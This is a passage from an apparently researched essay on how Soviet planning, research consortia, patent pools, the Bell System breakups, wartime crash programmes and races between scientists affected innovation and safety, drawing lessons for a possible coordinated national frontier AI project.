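In the Soviet Union, a planning committee, a science committee and the industrial ministries chose which technologies to introduce. They assigned the research to specialised institutes, told factories to make the resulting products, allocated the materials and fixed the prices. A ministry usually picked the factory only after the institute had finished its design, so designers rarely met the people who would make or use their product. Schroeder reports that the process typically took more than twice as long as in the West, and that many products were obsolete by the time they appeared.

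In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that pool all their findings make the fastest progress. Soviet ministries shared little with each other, even though the state owned every laboratory and had a national institute for distributing technical information. Common ownership gave nobody a strong reason to share, and secrecy kept much of the remaining information from people who could have used it.

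Factory managers were probably the biggest obstacle to innovation. Their bonuses depended on meeting output targets every month, quarter and year. A manager who fell slightly short lost a lot, while one who beat the target gained little and got a higher target the next time. Suppose a factory meets its target of 100 units a year, and a new machine would stop production for two months but raise output by 12 percent afterwards. In the first year the factory makes only 93 units, and the manager loses the bonus. From the second year on it makes 112, but the planners raise the target to 112, so the manager earns the same bonus as before and never makes up for the one lost.

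Special bonuses for innovation were too small to make up for this. Berliner, in *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976), looked at prices, decision rules and organisation as well as incentives. Officials had eight or nine million prices to set, according to Kaser's (1978) review of the book, and the State Bank could not lend money for automation until it was satisfied that displaced workers had other jobs. Schroeder adds that old products often remained the most profitable because they kept the high prices officials had set when they were new, even after mass production had lowered their cost. A manager under pressure to innovate could change a product slightly, call it new and charge more for it.

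In a market economy, a newcomer with a better product can ruin a company that refuses to change. Berliner called this threat the "invisible foot" of competition. Soviet managers didn't face it, because nobody could start a rival firm and customers had to take the goods they were allocated. If a factory made losses for years, the banks and ministries paid its bills.

Berliner worked almost entirely from Soviet newspapers, journals and manuals, and admitted that his evidence was weaker than what researchers could collect in an open society. He could explain why managers avoided new products but could not measure how much each cause mattered. He also thought that limits on travel into and out of the country were perhaps the main reason the Soviet Union was not a leader in high technology. These limits came from the political system, and a coordinated AI project would not have to copy them.

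### Counting breakthroughs

In *Innovation and Dynamism* (2010), the Hungarian economist János Kornai argued that capitalism had produced every revolutionary new product for civilian use, while socialism had at most developed new military products. *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm*, by Guo, Huang and colleagues, cites a later count by Kornai in which 86 of the 87 revolutionary innovations made during the Soviet Union's existence came from capitalist economies.

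The size of the capitalist world can't easily explain such a lopsided result. Suppose the socialist countries, given their populations and incomes, should have had a 10 percent chance of producing each innovation. They would then have produced about nine of the 87, and the probability of their producing one or none would be about 0.1 percent. If their chance of producing each innovation was only 5 percent, that probability rises to about 6 percent. Both figures assume the innovations were independent, but they were not, since a country that fell behind in computers, for instance, would also miss the many products that depend on them.

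The choice of what to count matters more, because a list of civilian products leaves out tanks, missiles, satellites and nuclear weapons, where the Soviet Union put its best engineers and did well. Products also look revolutionary partly because companies sold them around the world, which socialist factories had little reason or opportunity to do. Scientists in socialist countries did make important civilian inventions. The Czech chemist Otto Wichterle, for example, developed the soft contact lens, but an American company turned it into a global product. Kornai's count is therefore good evidence that planned economies were bad at finding and spreading new consumer goods, but poor evidence of what they could do when their leaders badly wanted one particular technology.

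### Why planners found it hard to close bad projects

Kornai also introduced the soft budget constraint, the expectation that a failing project will get more money instead of closing. Even a planner who is neither weak nor corrupt and cares only about value for money can have this problem. Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, built a model of how it affects research, and Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, set out the model's steps.

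Suppose a project needs 10 for research and 30 for development. A good project then brings in 70 on average, a gain of 30. A bad one needs another 50 before it brings in the same 70, so it loses 20. Nobody can tell the two apart at the start. Inventors learn which kind they have during research, but the funder learns only after development.

By then the planner has spent 40 and can't get it back. Finishing the project costs 50 and brings in 70, so the planner pays. Inventors know this in advance and benefit personally from completing any project, so those with bad projects keep quiet after the research stage and carry on.

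In a market economy, many investors supply the money, and a second investor who joins a project halfway can't see how well the first has supervised it. The second investor wants a fixed share of the return, which gives the first less reason to supervise carefully. This worsens the project's prospects, so a rescue may no longer be worthwhile. It helps that rescues are difficult, because inventors who expect no rescue abandon bad projects after the research stage, losing 10 instead of 20.

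Planners who can't stop bad projects later try to keep them out at the start. Suppose that half of 100 proposals are bad, and that a committee can judge them all in advance. Its work takes a year, which reduces the value of all later gains and losses by a tenth. The total gain then depends on how often the committee is right:

| Who pays, and whether a committee screens proposals | Committee right 90% of the time | Committee right 70% of the time |
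|---|---|---|
| Planner, no screening | 500 | 500 |
| Planner, screening | 1,125 | 675 |
| Many investors, no screening | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Many investors, screening | 1,170 | 810 |

When experts understand the technology well, the planner and the investors both use the committee, and the planner does almost as well as the investors. When experts understand it poorly, the investors skip the committee, try every project and drop the ones that fail. The planner still needs the committee, so 15 of the 50 good projects never start, the rest start a year late, and the total gain is a third smaller than the investors'.

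Qian and Xu also find that the planner's disadvantage grows when the research stage costs little, since investors can then fund many ideas and abandon most of them. A planner may run fewer projects in parallel, especially in the most uncertain fields. They argue that this explains why planned economies did so badly in computers but not in nuclear technology or aerospace, where scientists already knew the relevant physics.

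Soft budgets also exist in market economies. Maskin and Xu mention the American government's rescue of savings banks, and a company can be as reluctant as a ministry to close a project it has already paid for. Soviet planners also did not always rescue failures. Harrison (2003) studied Soviet attempts to build steam-powered aircraft and concluded that officials ended them in good time, in 1939, despite the money already spent. The model describes a strong temptation that a determined government can sometimes resist.

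### Computers: copying a moving target

In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base its main line of computers on IBM's System/360, a family of machines that could all run the same programs. Until then, Soviet institutes had produced many designs that could not run each other's software. Copying IBM offered a common standard and a large stock of existing programs, and other Soviet bloc countries could share the work. Several leading Soviet designers objected that the country would commit itself to a design that was already several years old.

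The first Soviet-bloc copies of IBM's System/360 went into production in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced that system's successor. Chan (2015) reports that the Soviet Union was about 20 years behind in computing by the late 1980s. In 1986 it had about 10,000 mainframes and minicomputers, compared with 1.3 million in the United States.

The decision to copy does not fully explain this. Soviet computing already lagged when the government made that decision, Western export controls kept out advanced equipment, and factories struggled to make reliable components. Domestic designs might have done no better, but choosing one standard for the whole bloc removed the chance to find out, just before the technology changed direction. In 1968, few experts anywhere expected cheap personal computers to matter more than mainframes, but American start-ups could bet on that idea without a ministry's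 approval.

### Jet engines: rivals inside the plan

In Soviet military research, designers often proposed the projects and competed for money to carry them out. *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions* (Harrison, 2004) uses declassified archives to trace how jet and rocket engines for aircraft were developed from 1932 to 1946, and counts 18 major projects at about 15 research establishments. The money came from the armed forces, the industrial ministries and sometimes Stalin. Officials mostly reacted to proposals, because they knew too little about the technology to plan it from above.

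A designer who was refused by one office could try another, whereas refusal by a single committee might have ended the project. Arkhip Liul'ka, who became the leading Soviet designer of turbojets, could not persuade his own institute in Kharkov to back him. He went to Moscow, where a fellow designer helped him get some money. He also won over a minister and eventually wrote to the prime minister. He had proper funding by the end of 1939, three years after he started.

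The competition also had drawbacks. Designers spent much of their time lobbying and began projects without permission, and in 1942 the director of one institute complained that 10 of his engineers were working on 26 topics. Competition did not stop officials from abandoning good ideas, either. Days after the German invasion in 1941, they stopped Liul'ka's work in favour of a rocket-powered fighter, a project that ended in catastrophe in early 1943. A German turbojet aircraft had already flown in 1939.

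Officials did close projects, many of them between 1937 and 1939, but not always for technical reasons. During Stalin's purges in those years, accusations against "enemies of the people" discredited the main rocket institute, and the secret police ran some design bureaus as prisons. The purges may have made budget limits stricter, but they also removed some of the people who understood the work.

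Harrison judges the system a success, in the sense that Soviet weapons designers kept up with the world's best and occasionally led them. Between 1944 and 1946, once the jet engine was known to work, the government ended the competition and returned to direct control. This fits Qian and Xu's reasoning, since central selection works better when people know what they are selecting. But it also complicates their account of aerospace, because the Soviet Union coped with the earlier uncertainty by letting designers compete rather than by screening proposals well. Scientists understood the theory of jet engines in the 1930s, but nobody knew whether one could be built, and in June 1940 the American National Academy of Sciences declared the turbojet infeasible.

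### The Moon: rivals who would not work together

Sergei Korolev and Valentin Glushko worked together on a rocket-powered aircraft in the 1930s. By the 1960s, Korolev led the development of Soviet space rockets and Glushko was the country's foremost builder of rocket engines, but they were no longer willing to cooperate. They disagreed bitterly about which fuel a Moon rocket should use, and Glushko refused to build the engines Korolev wanted. Korolev turned to a bureau that specialised in aircraft engines. Meanwhile, a third designer, Vladimir Chelomei, was developing his own spacecraft to fly around the Moon.

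The Soviet government did not commit to landing a person on the Moon until August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy had set that goal for the United States. Korolev's rocket, the N1, had 30 engines in its first stage, and engineers never fired the complete stage on the ground before launching it. All four test flights failed between 1969 and 1972, and the government cancelled the programme in 1974.

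A late start, a tight budget and Korolev's death in 1966 would have made success difficult even without the feud. Still, the contrast with jet engines suggests that competition within a planned economy helps when projects are inexpensive. Harrison estimates that all Soviet research on jet propulsion for aircraft in the 1930s and 1940s cost at most about $10 million. At that price, a country can afford many rival projects and let most of them fail. A Moon rocket needed the best engine builder, the best rocket designer and most of the money in one project, but the Soviet leadership let its designers divide them despite having formal control.

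### What East Germany gained by spying

Copying was a regular part of innovation in planned economies, and historians have unusually good records of it for East Germany. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, ran informants inside Western companies and universities. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the Stasi's database to measure what the country gained from these informants between 1970 and 1989.

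The database holds 189,725 pieces of information, each with a date, a source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign the information to 16 industries. They tested whether the productivity gap between West and East Germany narrowed over the next three years in industries that had received more information relative to their size. Productivity means output from a given amount of labour and equipment. They also accounted for the initial gap and for patent applications in both countries, which they used as a measure of ordinary research.

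In Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 version, the ratio of Western to Eastern productivity fell by about 7 percent in an industry that received one standard deviation more information. The Stasi might have targeted industries that were about to catch up anyway, which would exaggerate the effect. Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked only at changes in the flow of information that the Stasi probably had not chosen, such as those after productive informants stopped reporting. The estimated effects were larger, if anything. The stolen information also had no clear relation to West Germany's productivity gap with 18 other developed economies, as one would expect if it helped only East Germany.

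Estimates of East Germany's total benefit from espionage vary. According to the 2017 version, the average productivity gap of 189 percent would have been only 6.3 percentage points wider without spying, which means East German productivity would have been 2 or 3 percent lower relative to West Germany's. The published version puts the figure at 13.3 percent. Even by the higher estimate, East Germany remained far behind. The benefit was greater in electronics, where the 2017 version estimates that the 1989 gap of 416 percent would have been 562 percent without espionage. A small number of high-quality items accounted for most of the gains, and industries that were already close to the West German level benefited most.

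Spying also seems to have displaced research at home. When an industry received more stolen information, it tended to apply for fewer patents. Part of this drop may not reflect less research, because a factory that builds a stolen design has nothing of its own to patent, even if its engineers worked hard to adapt it. But the historian Kristie Macrakis, working from Stasi files, also concluded that East Germany's own innovation suffered as the country put more resources into theft. Meyersson, in an article excerpted by the technology news site OODA Loop, called espionage "a way to keep up" but not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

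### China's mixed system

Present-day China combines state direction with strong competition, so it is a better guide to a modern coordinated economy than the Soviet Union. Maskin and Xu describe research that traces part of China's success to the central government handing much of its financial authority to local governments, which it had done even before the reforms of the late 1970s. Local governments had limited funds and competed to attract investment, so rescuing a failing factory left less money for the roads and power supply that would bring in new ones. Factories therefore faced harder budget limits even though the state had not given up ownership.

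More recent evidence supports this. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (2026) studies a budget reform that tightened local finances and led local governments to replace subsidies with investments in companies. Fewer new firms appeared where the reform had more effect, but they were of higher quality, and innovation improved. Public money can apparently support innovation better when officials have less of it to spend on subsidies, though the fall in new firms could also mean that some unconventional ideas were never tried.

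Other parts of the Chinese system resemble the Soviet one. *Haste Makes Waste* documents that since the mid-2000s Chinese governments have set numerical targets for innovation, often for the total number of patents, and paid large subsidies to reach them. A target for total patents rewards ten trivial patents more than one important one, much as Soviet pricing rewarded slightly altered products. Local officials also have less reason to experiment now. According to VoxChina's *Laboratories of Autocracy*, officials who tried out new policies were more likely to be promoted before 2013, but since then promotion has favored those who carry out central orders quickly and thoroughly.

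In China, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other companies build competing models, with different owners and technical approaches, while the state supports and regulates the industry. Their progress is therefore evidence for competition under state guidance, but we can't use it to judge how well a single Chinese project would do.

### How far the record applies to frontier AI

Planning slowed new consumer products much more than it slowed the few projects leaders cared about most. A single national AI project would almost certainly have the same priority. It could take the best staff and chips from other uses, and its managers would not have to wait for a ministry to approve every part. The general Soviet lag therefore overstates how much such a project would slow frontier development. If the project also decided who could use frontier models, the lag would be a better guide to what might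 happen to the thousands of smaller products that companies build on those models.

But priority did not remove the difficulty of choosing between uncertain ideas. In this respect AI looks more like computing in the 1960s than nuclear engineering, since researchers often can't predict which method will work until they try it. Early experiments on small models are also cheap compared with a full training run. Qian and Xu expect central screening to do most harm under these two conditions. A single project could reduce the harm by funding several teams with different ideas and letting a team rejected by one committee apply to another, as Liul'ka did. It would then have to stop funding the unsuccessful teams and merge the rest before the largest training runs, when there might be enough chips for only one such run.

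Soviet planners could also often see from Western products what was possible and which approach had worked, guidance that a leading AI project would lack. Schroeder notes that Soviet innovations tended to imitate foreign ones. A national project that trailed a foreign rival could copy it in the same way. If one project included all the world's leading developers, it would have nobody to copy, and its mistakes about which research to pursue would be harder to notice. The East German record suggests that a merger would slow the leader more than the followers.

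Secrecy may be the most relevant part of the Soviet experience. Democracies that merged their AI developers would not have to imitate Soviet repression, poverty or isolation, but they would probably keep the project's findings secret to stop rivals from stealing them. This would limit the exchange of ideas that makes pooling research attractive.

None of these studies measured spending on safety, but the incentives they describe would affect it. A manager whose bonus depends on this month's output has the same reason to avoid a long safety test as to avoid installing a new machine. An AI project with fixed dates for capability milestones could put its managers under the same pressure, even without a competitor. A soft budget could help or harm safety. If testers found a serious fault late in development, a project that expected more money could afford to spend another year fixing it, while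 a private company might run out of funds or lose its customers. But if the fault could not be fixed, the same project might continue because it had already spent so much. To prevent this, its backers would need to give someone outside the project the power to stop it, and set the conditions for stopping before the money was gone.

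## Research consortia, patent pools, monopolies and crash programmes

Soviet laboratories shared little even though the state owned them all. Rival companies have more to hide, so it isn't obvious how much they would contribute to joint research. In market economies, though, economists can often compare firms or technologies in a joint arrangement with similar ones outside it.

### Consortia

In 1987, after losing sales to Japan, 14 American chipmakers founded a research consortium called Sematech. Each paid in 1 percent of its chip sales, up to $15 million a year, and the US government roughly matched the total. More than half of the 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies.

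Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared Sematech members with other American chip firms, using data on 71 companies from 1970 to 1993 and controlling for each firm's usual research spending, its age and the year. Membership lowered a firm's research spending, including its payments to Sematech, by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. A cut of 1.4 percent of sales comes to about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of research spending by all the firms in the data.

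Irwin and Klenow think the members stopped duplicating one another's experiments. By their formula, this could be true even if a dollar of Sematech's research was only as useful to a member as about nine cents of its own. If 14 equal firms each pay in 1 percent of sales and the government matches the money, each gets access to research worth 28 percent of its own sales. If a member's total research spending, including dues, then falls by 1.4 percent of sales, it has cut its own research by 2.4 percent of sales, or about nine percent of the research it gained access to.

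The less flattering explanation is that Sematech's members cut research spending because they expected less competition from each other. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that set research budgets jointly spend less when little of their research leaks to each other. But Sematech let members decide how much to spend on their own research, which counts against this explanation. The best test would be whether members' technology kept improving as fast as before, but Irwin and Klenow found the productivity figures too erratic to tell. Members' profits rose, as would be expected under either explanation.

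The data also cover only 6 of the 14 members, because they exclude companies such as IBM and Motorola that did not make most of their money from chips. Members chose to join, so they may have differed from other firms in ways the comparison misses. *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003) called the effect small and only marginally significant, although seven of Irwin and Klenow's eight main estimates pass the usual test of statistical significance.

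In 1989 Sematech spent less than $30 million on projects with the companies that supply chipmaking equipment. In 1991 it spent about $130 million of its $233 million budget on such projects. Three members left, complaining that Sematech had given up its original aim of developing processes for more advanced chips. The rival members apparently found it easier to work together on the tools they all bought than on the manufacturing methods they competed on. AI developers might likewise agree to share work on security or testing long before they shared training methods.

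*When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) studied about 145 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. It compared members' patenting in the technologies each consortium targeted with that of similar firms outside the consortium. Simple comparisons suggested large gains from membership, but the estimated gain fell to about 5 percent when the study also adjusted for each firm's usual level of patenting in the technology.

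In many of these consortia, the consortium itself had to own the patents from joint work. Members' lead over outsiders shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when most consortia were ending, and then grew again. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms held back useful discoveries until they could patent them in their own names. Firms also ran private research alongside the joint work when they thought a technology would make money.

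Some consortia did much better than others. Branstetter and Sakakibara estimate that a consortium whose research was one standard deviation more basic than average raised its members' patenting by about a third more. Consortia also did better when members worked on similar technologies and could use what the others learned. Both results fit the theory that cooperation helps most when firms can easily benefit from each other's research. Consortia of direct competitors seem to have done worse, but that pattern weakens in the stricter tests. The measure of how basic the research was is also imprecise, because it comes from a survey of managers, most of whom were recalling finished projects.

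The size of a consortium's budget made little difference, though Branstetter and Sakakibara had only rough figures for who spent what. Their earlier paper, *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), found that joining a consortium often led firms to spend more on research, whereas Sematech's members spent less. Joint research can evidently either replace a firm's own work or give the firm more to build on.

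### Patent pools

In a patent pool, companies combine their patents so that each can use them all. This can let companies use a technology that several patent owners would otherwise block. In 1917, American officials encouraged the Wright brothers' company and its rival Curtiss to pool their aircraft patents. *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* reports that production rose from 83 planes in 1916 to 11,950 in 1918. War orders must explain much of that increase. A pool that helps companies build existing designs may still weaken their incentive to invent new ones.

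Lampe and Moser (2013), in *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation*, studied 20 American industries in which patent pools formed in the 1930s, when the government had largely stopped enforcing competition law. They compared narrow fields of technology that had pooled patents to closely related fields that had none. Each additional pooled patent reduced patenting in its field by about 14 percent. Nearly all of the decline came from fields in which the pool combined competing firms' patents.

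| Field of technology | Number of fields | Patents a year before the pool | Patents a year after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled patents from several firms | 38 | 4.2 | 2.6 | −56% |
| Several pooled patents from one firm | 68 | 2.9 | 2.8 | None detectable |
| One pooled patent | 327 | 2.3 | 2.3 | None detectable |
| No pooled patents | 828 | 2.7 | 2.9 | Comparison group |

The drop is only slightly smaller when Lampe and Moser give more weight to patents that later inventors cited, so trivial patents do not account for it. It came mainly from outsiders, who filed about 97 percent of the patents, and leaving out pool members' own patents barely changes the result. Outsiders had good reason to patent less, since they now faced a group of large firms that could sue them together. One pool, for furniture covers, filed its first lawsuit nine days after it formed. Other pools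 divided up the market so that members no longer competed.

Colour film is an example of what such an agreement could delay. In the early 1930s Technicolor filmed on three strips at once, which was expensive and required a special camera. Both Technicolor and Kodak were working on a single-strip film for ordinary cameras. In 1934 they pooled their patents, Kodak agreed not to process the new film commercially in the format that studios used, and the work slowed. Court orders ended the arrangement in 1948 and 1950, and Kodak brought out a good single-strip film in 1950. The share of American films shot in colour rose from 20 percent that year to 58 percent in 1954, although competition from black-and-white television had also given Hollywood a new reason to pay for colour.

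The largest estimate comes from only 38 fields, and companies may have formed pools where they expected progress to slow anyway. Patenting in pooled and unpooled fields followed similar trends until the pools formed, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. These pools also operated with almost no legal supervision. An AI consortium with an antitrust waiver (government permission for rivals to make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid) would be in a similar position unless the waiver limited suing outsiders and dividing markets.

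### Opening and breaking up the Bell System

Until the 1980s, the Bell System carried most American telephone calls, made most of the equipment and owned Bell Labs, which invented the transistor and the solar cell. It is probably the best real example of Schumpeter's protected firm that can afford ambitious research. The government intervened against it twice, once making it share its knowledge and once ending its control of its market, so the effects of each can be seen separately.

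In 1956 Bell settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared these patents with closely matched patents belonging to other companies. In the paper's 2017 version, other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose by 17 percent over the next five years. Citations by start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32 percent, and those by large, established companies by about 6 percent.

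All of this growth came from outside the telephone equipment industry. Bell's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so a newcomer could use Bell's inventions but had almost nobody to sell to. The study measures citations, which show that inventors built on Bell's work but not how much their inventions were worth. Regulators set Bell's profits, so it lost less by giving patents away than an ordinary company would. A rule that forced AI developers to publish their methods might therefore discourage research more.

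Bell lost its hold on the market in 1984, when a second antitrust case separated the local telephone companies from the rest of the business. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. After the breakup was announced in 1982, patenting in Bell's technologies rose by 19 percent relative to the others (plausible range 7 to 31 percent), or more than 1,000 extra patents a year. Inventors also explored about 9 percent more distinct technical approaches.

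Many people feared at the time that the breakup would ruin Bell Labs. Watzinger and Schnitzer used a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric to estimate how many patents Bell would have filed without the breakup. Bell's successors filed 24 percent fewer than that estimate. But compared with a similar mix of companies, they produced more patents in the top tenth for later citations. The comparison is shaky because the government dropped its case against IBM on the day it announced Bell's breakup, which may have changed how IBM behaved.

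One breakup can't prove a general rule, and telephone technology was changing quickly in the 1980s for other reasons. However, Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar rise of 15 percent in oil technologies after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Both companies had controlled something their rivals needed, either telephone lines or oil transport, so the results support keeping essential resources open to competitors more strongly than they support maximizing the number of competitors. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a project that controlled access to advanced chips.

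### When more rivals did not help

Computer processors are a partial exception to the pattern at Bell. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, built a model of competition between Intel and its smaller rival AMD and fitted it to market data. When they removed AMD from the model, processors improved 4.2 percent faster. Processors last for years, so a monopolist still has to compete with the ones it has already sold, and it can charge more for each improvement. Higher prices still left buyers in the model $12 billion a year worse off.

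This is a simulation, since nobody has observed Intel without AMD. Something close to that happened when AMD fell far behind in the early 2010s. Intel's mainstream desktop processors stayed at four processing cores until 2017, and moved to six a few months after AMD released one with eight. Intel also had manufacturing problems, so a lack of competition may not fully explain this. Goettler adds in a summary of the research that competition does speed up innovation in the model if buyers care much more about quality than price, or if the market is growing fast. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI.

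Evidence from the hard disk industry suggests that innovation rises with the first few competitors and then levels off. Mergers and closures reduced the industry from about a dozen manufacturers to three by 2016. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, used this history to estimate how firms decide to invest, merge or leave. Igami (2019) explains that allowing mergers can also encourage research before they happen, because firms are more willing to enter an industry and invest if they might later sell to a rival.

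Igami and Uetake conclude that authorities are about right to block mergers once three or fewer firms are left. Their 2016 draft put the best limit at five, so the exact number depends on details of the model. The overall pattern suggests that merging two of six AI developers would change the speed of research much less than merging the last two.

### Wartime research

In June 1941 the American government created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) under the engineer Vannevar Bush. OSRD signed more than 2,000 contracts, worth about half a billion dollars in total, with universities and companies for work on radar, medicines, explosives and, at first, the atomic bomb. The armed forces described what they needed, and OSRD found people to work on it. Most of these researchers stayed with their usual employers or joined a large university laboratory.

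Radar shows how much shared knowledge could help. In 1940 British scientists brought the Americans the cavity magnetron, which produced powerful radio waves short enough for radar sets that fitted into aircraft. Britain lacked the capacity to exploit it fully. Within weeks the Americans set up a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which designed about half the radar sets the Allies used.

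OSRD also paid for competing approaches to the same problem. With penicillin, some teams tried to make the drug chemically while others improved ways of growing the mould that produces it. The chemists did not succeed during the war, but better methods of growing the mould gave the Allies more than two million doses in time for the invasion of Normandy in June 1944.

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) examines how this spending affected later innovation by comparing local technology clusters, such as electronics in a particular county, by the share of their wartime patents that OSRD had funded. Clusters with a larger share kept producing more patents until at least the 1970s and gained more high-tech firms and jobs. American invention as a whole shifted towards the fields that OSRD had supported.

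OSRD sought out the strongest researchers, and the military kept funding many of the same places after the war, so the wartime contracts may not explain the whole effect. The comparison also can't separate the effects of coordination from those of funding. It shows that a centrally directed programme can leave behind an active market, provided the work takes place in many organisations that survive the programme.

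### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The US Army took over the atomic bomb project in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The Manhattan Project, as it became known, cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. Apollo landed people on the Moon just over eight years after President Kennedy announced the goal in May 1961. It cost about $25 billion, and in 1966 NASA spent more than 4 percent of the federal budget.

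The Manhattan Project had enough money to try several methods at once instead of guessing which would work. A bomb needed either plutonium, a metal that scientists had discovered only in 1940 or 1941, or a rare form of uranium. The project built reactors to make plutonium and huge plants for three methods of separating out the rare uranium, in several cases before the method had worked on a small scale. No separation method was good enough alone, so engineers eventually ran uranium through all three in turn.

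An alternative design saved the plutonium bomb. The laboratory at Los Alamos had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun, but in 1944 it discovered that plutonium from the reactors would go off too early and fizzle. A small group had already been studying a design that used explosives to squeeze the metal from all sides. Within weeks Robert Oppenheimer, the director, had reorganised the laboratory around this design, which worked at its first test a year later.

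Caution also saved time. Engineers from the chemical company DuPont insisted on building the first large reactor with about a third more fuel channels than the physicists thought necessary. In September 1944 the reactor unexpectedly shut itself down because a by-product was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. The extra channels let the engineers add enough fuel to compensate. Without them, the reactor would have needed a long rebuild.

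Apollo relied less on building alternatives. NASA compared several ways of reaching the Moon on paper, chose one in 1962 and had companies compete for the contracts. To save time, it flew all the stages of its Moon rocket together on the first launch instead of adding them one flight at a time. It could take that risk because it had tested each stage on the ground, including the complete first stage, a test Soviet engineers never ran on their own Moon rocket.

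Both programmes also had a target that everyone could recognise, which was to explode a bomb in one case and to bring astronauts back from the Moon in the other. Managers could judge every proposal by whether it brought that target closer. "Artificial general intelligence" is much vaguer, and a national AI project might spend years chasing test scores that turn out not to matter.

These programmes are famous because they succeeded, so they make the method look better than it is. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States also spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber, using many of the same kinds of contractors and laboratories, and never flew an aircraft on nuclear power. These programmes also have no comparison group, whereas the pools and Bell did, so nobody knows how quickly several competing American atomic bomb projects with the same total budget would have finished.

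Still, the difference between the crash programmes and the patent pools makes sense. Like the Bell System, the worst pools kept out firms that might have sold something better. The Manhattan Project and Apollo displaced no such firms, because atomic bombs and Moon rockets had no market, and they brought together money and knowledge that no company would have supplied. A merger of today's AI developers would remove rivals and pool resources. Whether it sped up research would depend largely on whether AI was short of computing power, which a merger can pool, or of new ideas, which rivals may be better at finding.

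Merging domestic teams also did not end the pressure of a race. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project. By late 1944 Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany was far from building one, but the work did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined only because of the German threat, left, but nearly everyone else stayed. The United States was still at war with Japan, and the project had its own momentum.

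### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project also faced a possible catastrophe that would have killed people far beyond the countries at war. In July 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, California, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion released enough heat to ignite the surrounding air, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

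Oppenheimer took seriously Teller's idea that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and travelled to Michigan to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton. The physicist Hans Bethe soon found mistakes in Teller's assumptions. The burning air would lose heat as radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out. The writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that there had ever been a real chance.

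Scientists at Los Alamos continued to check the calculation. A report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller concluded that the losses would always exceed the gains, even under pessimistic assumptions. But the report is dated August 1946, a year after the first test, and it still called further work on the subject "highly desirable".

The project handled the question well in some respects. A scientist could raise an alarming idea, the director acted on it at once, and the people who checked it were among the best in the world. It helped that a few physicists could do the check with pencil and paper while everyone else carried on, so it hardly delayed the project.

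However, everyone who checked the answer worked for the project, and secrecy kept outside physicists from looking for errors. Designers from the same community later assumed, wrongly, that one form of lithium in an American hydrogen bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. When the bomb was detonated in 1954, the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted, and its fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. AI researchers have no theory as reliable as the nuclear physics of 1942 for calculating the chance of losing control of an advanced system. They would probably have to run long experiments, which people rushing to finish a project would find much harder to accept than a few weeks of arithmetic.

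## Statistical studies of competition and safety in other fields

Nobody knows whether the Manhattan Project's scientists would have been more careful without the fear of a German bomb, because there was no second project to compare them with. In fields where many people or firms do similar work, economists can compare those who face strong competition with those who face little. Catastrophes are too rare to compare this way, so they count smaller failures, such as hospital deaths, emergency shutdowns and inaccurate measurements.

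### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which helps drug designers find molecules that bind to those proteins. They grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them and build a model of the atoms that fits the pattern of scattered X-rays. The first team to publish gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication receive 21 percent fewer citations and are less likely to publish in top journals.

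In a companion paper, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether this pressure makes the science worse. They used 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, including only the first structure released for each protein. The archive's software checks every structure, so scientists can't inflate their own scores. Hill and Stein combined three of the software's measures into one index of quality. The first is resolution, or how much detail the X-ray data contain. The second is how well the scientist's model of the protein fits about a tenth of the data, which the scientist sets aside while building the model. The third is the number of places where the model bends the protein at angles that real proteins rarely form.

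They also had to estimate how much was at stake in each project before it started. They did this by predicting how often other papers would cite the structure in its first three years, using only facts known in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explains only about 18 percent of the variation in citations, but it roughly ranks the projects by how attractive they looked.

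Hill and Stein then compared projects at the 90th percentile of this ranking with projects at the 10th. The more promising projects were over 60 percent more likely to end in a race between teams, and scientists completed them faster and to a lower standard. The same lead scientist produced lower-quality structures on promising projects than on others, so careless scientists choosing the most exciting topics don't fully explain the pattern.

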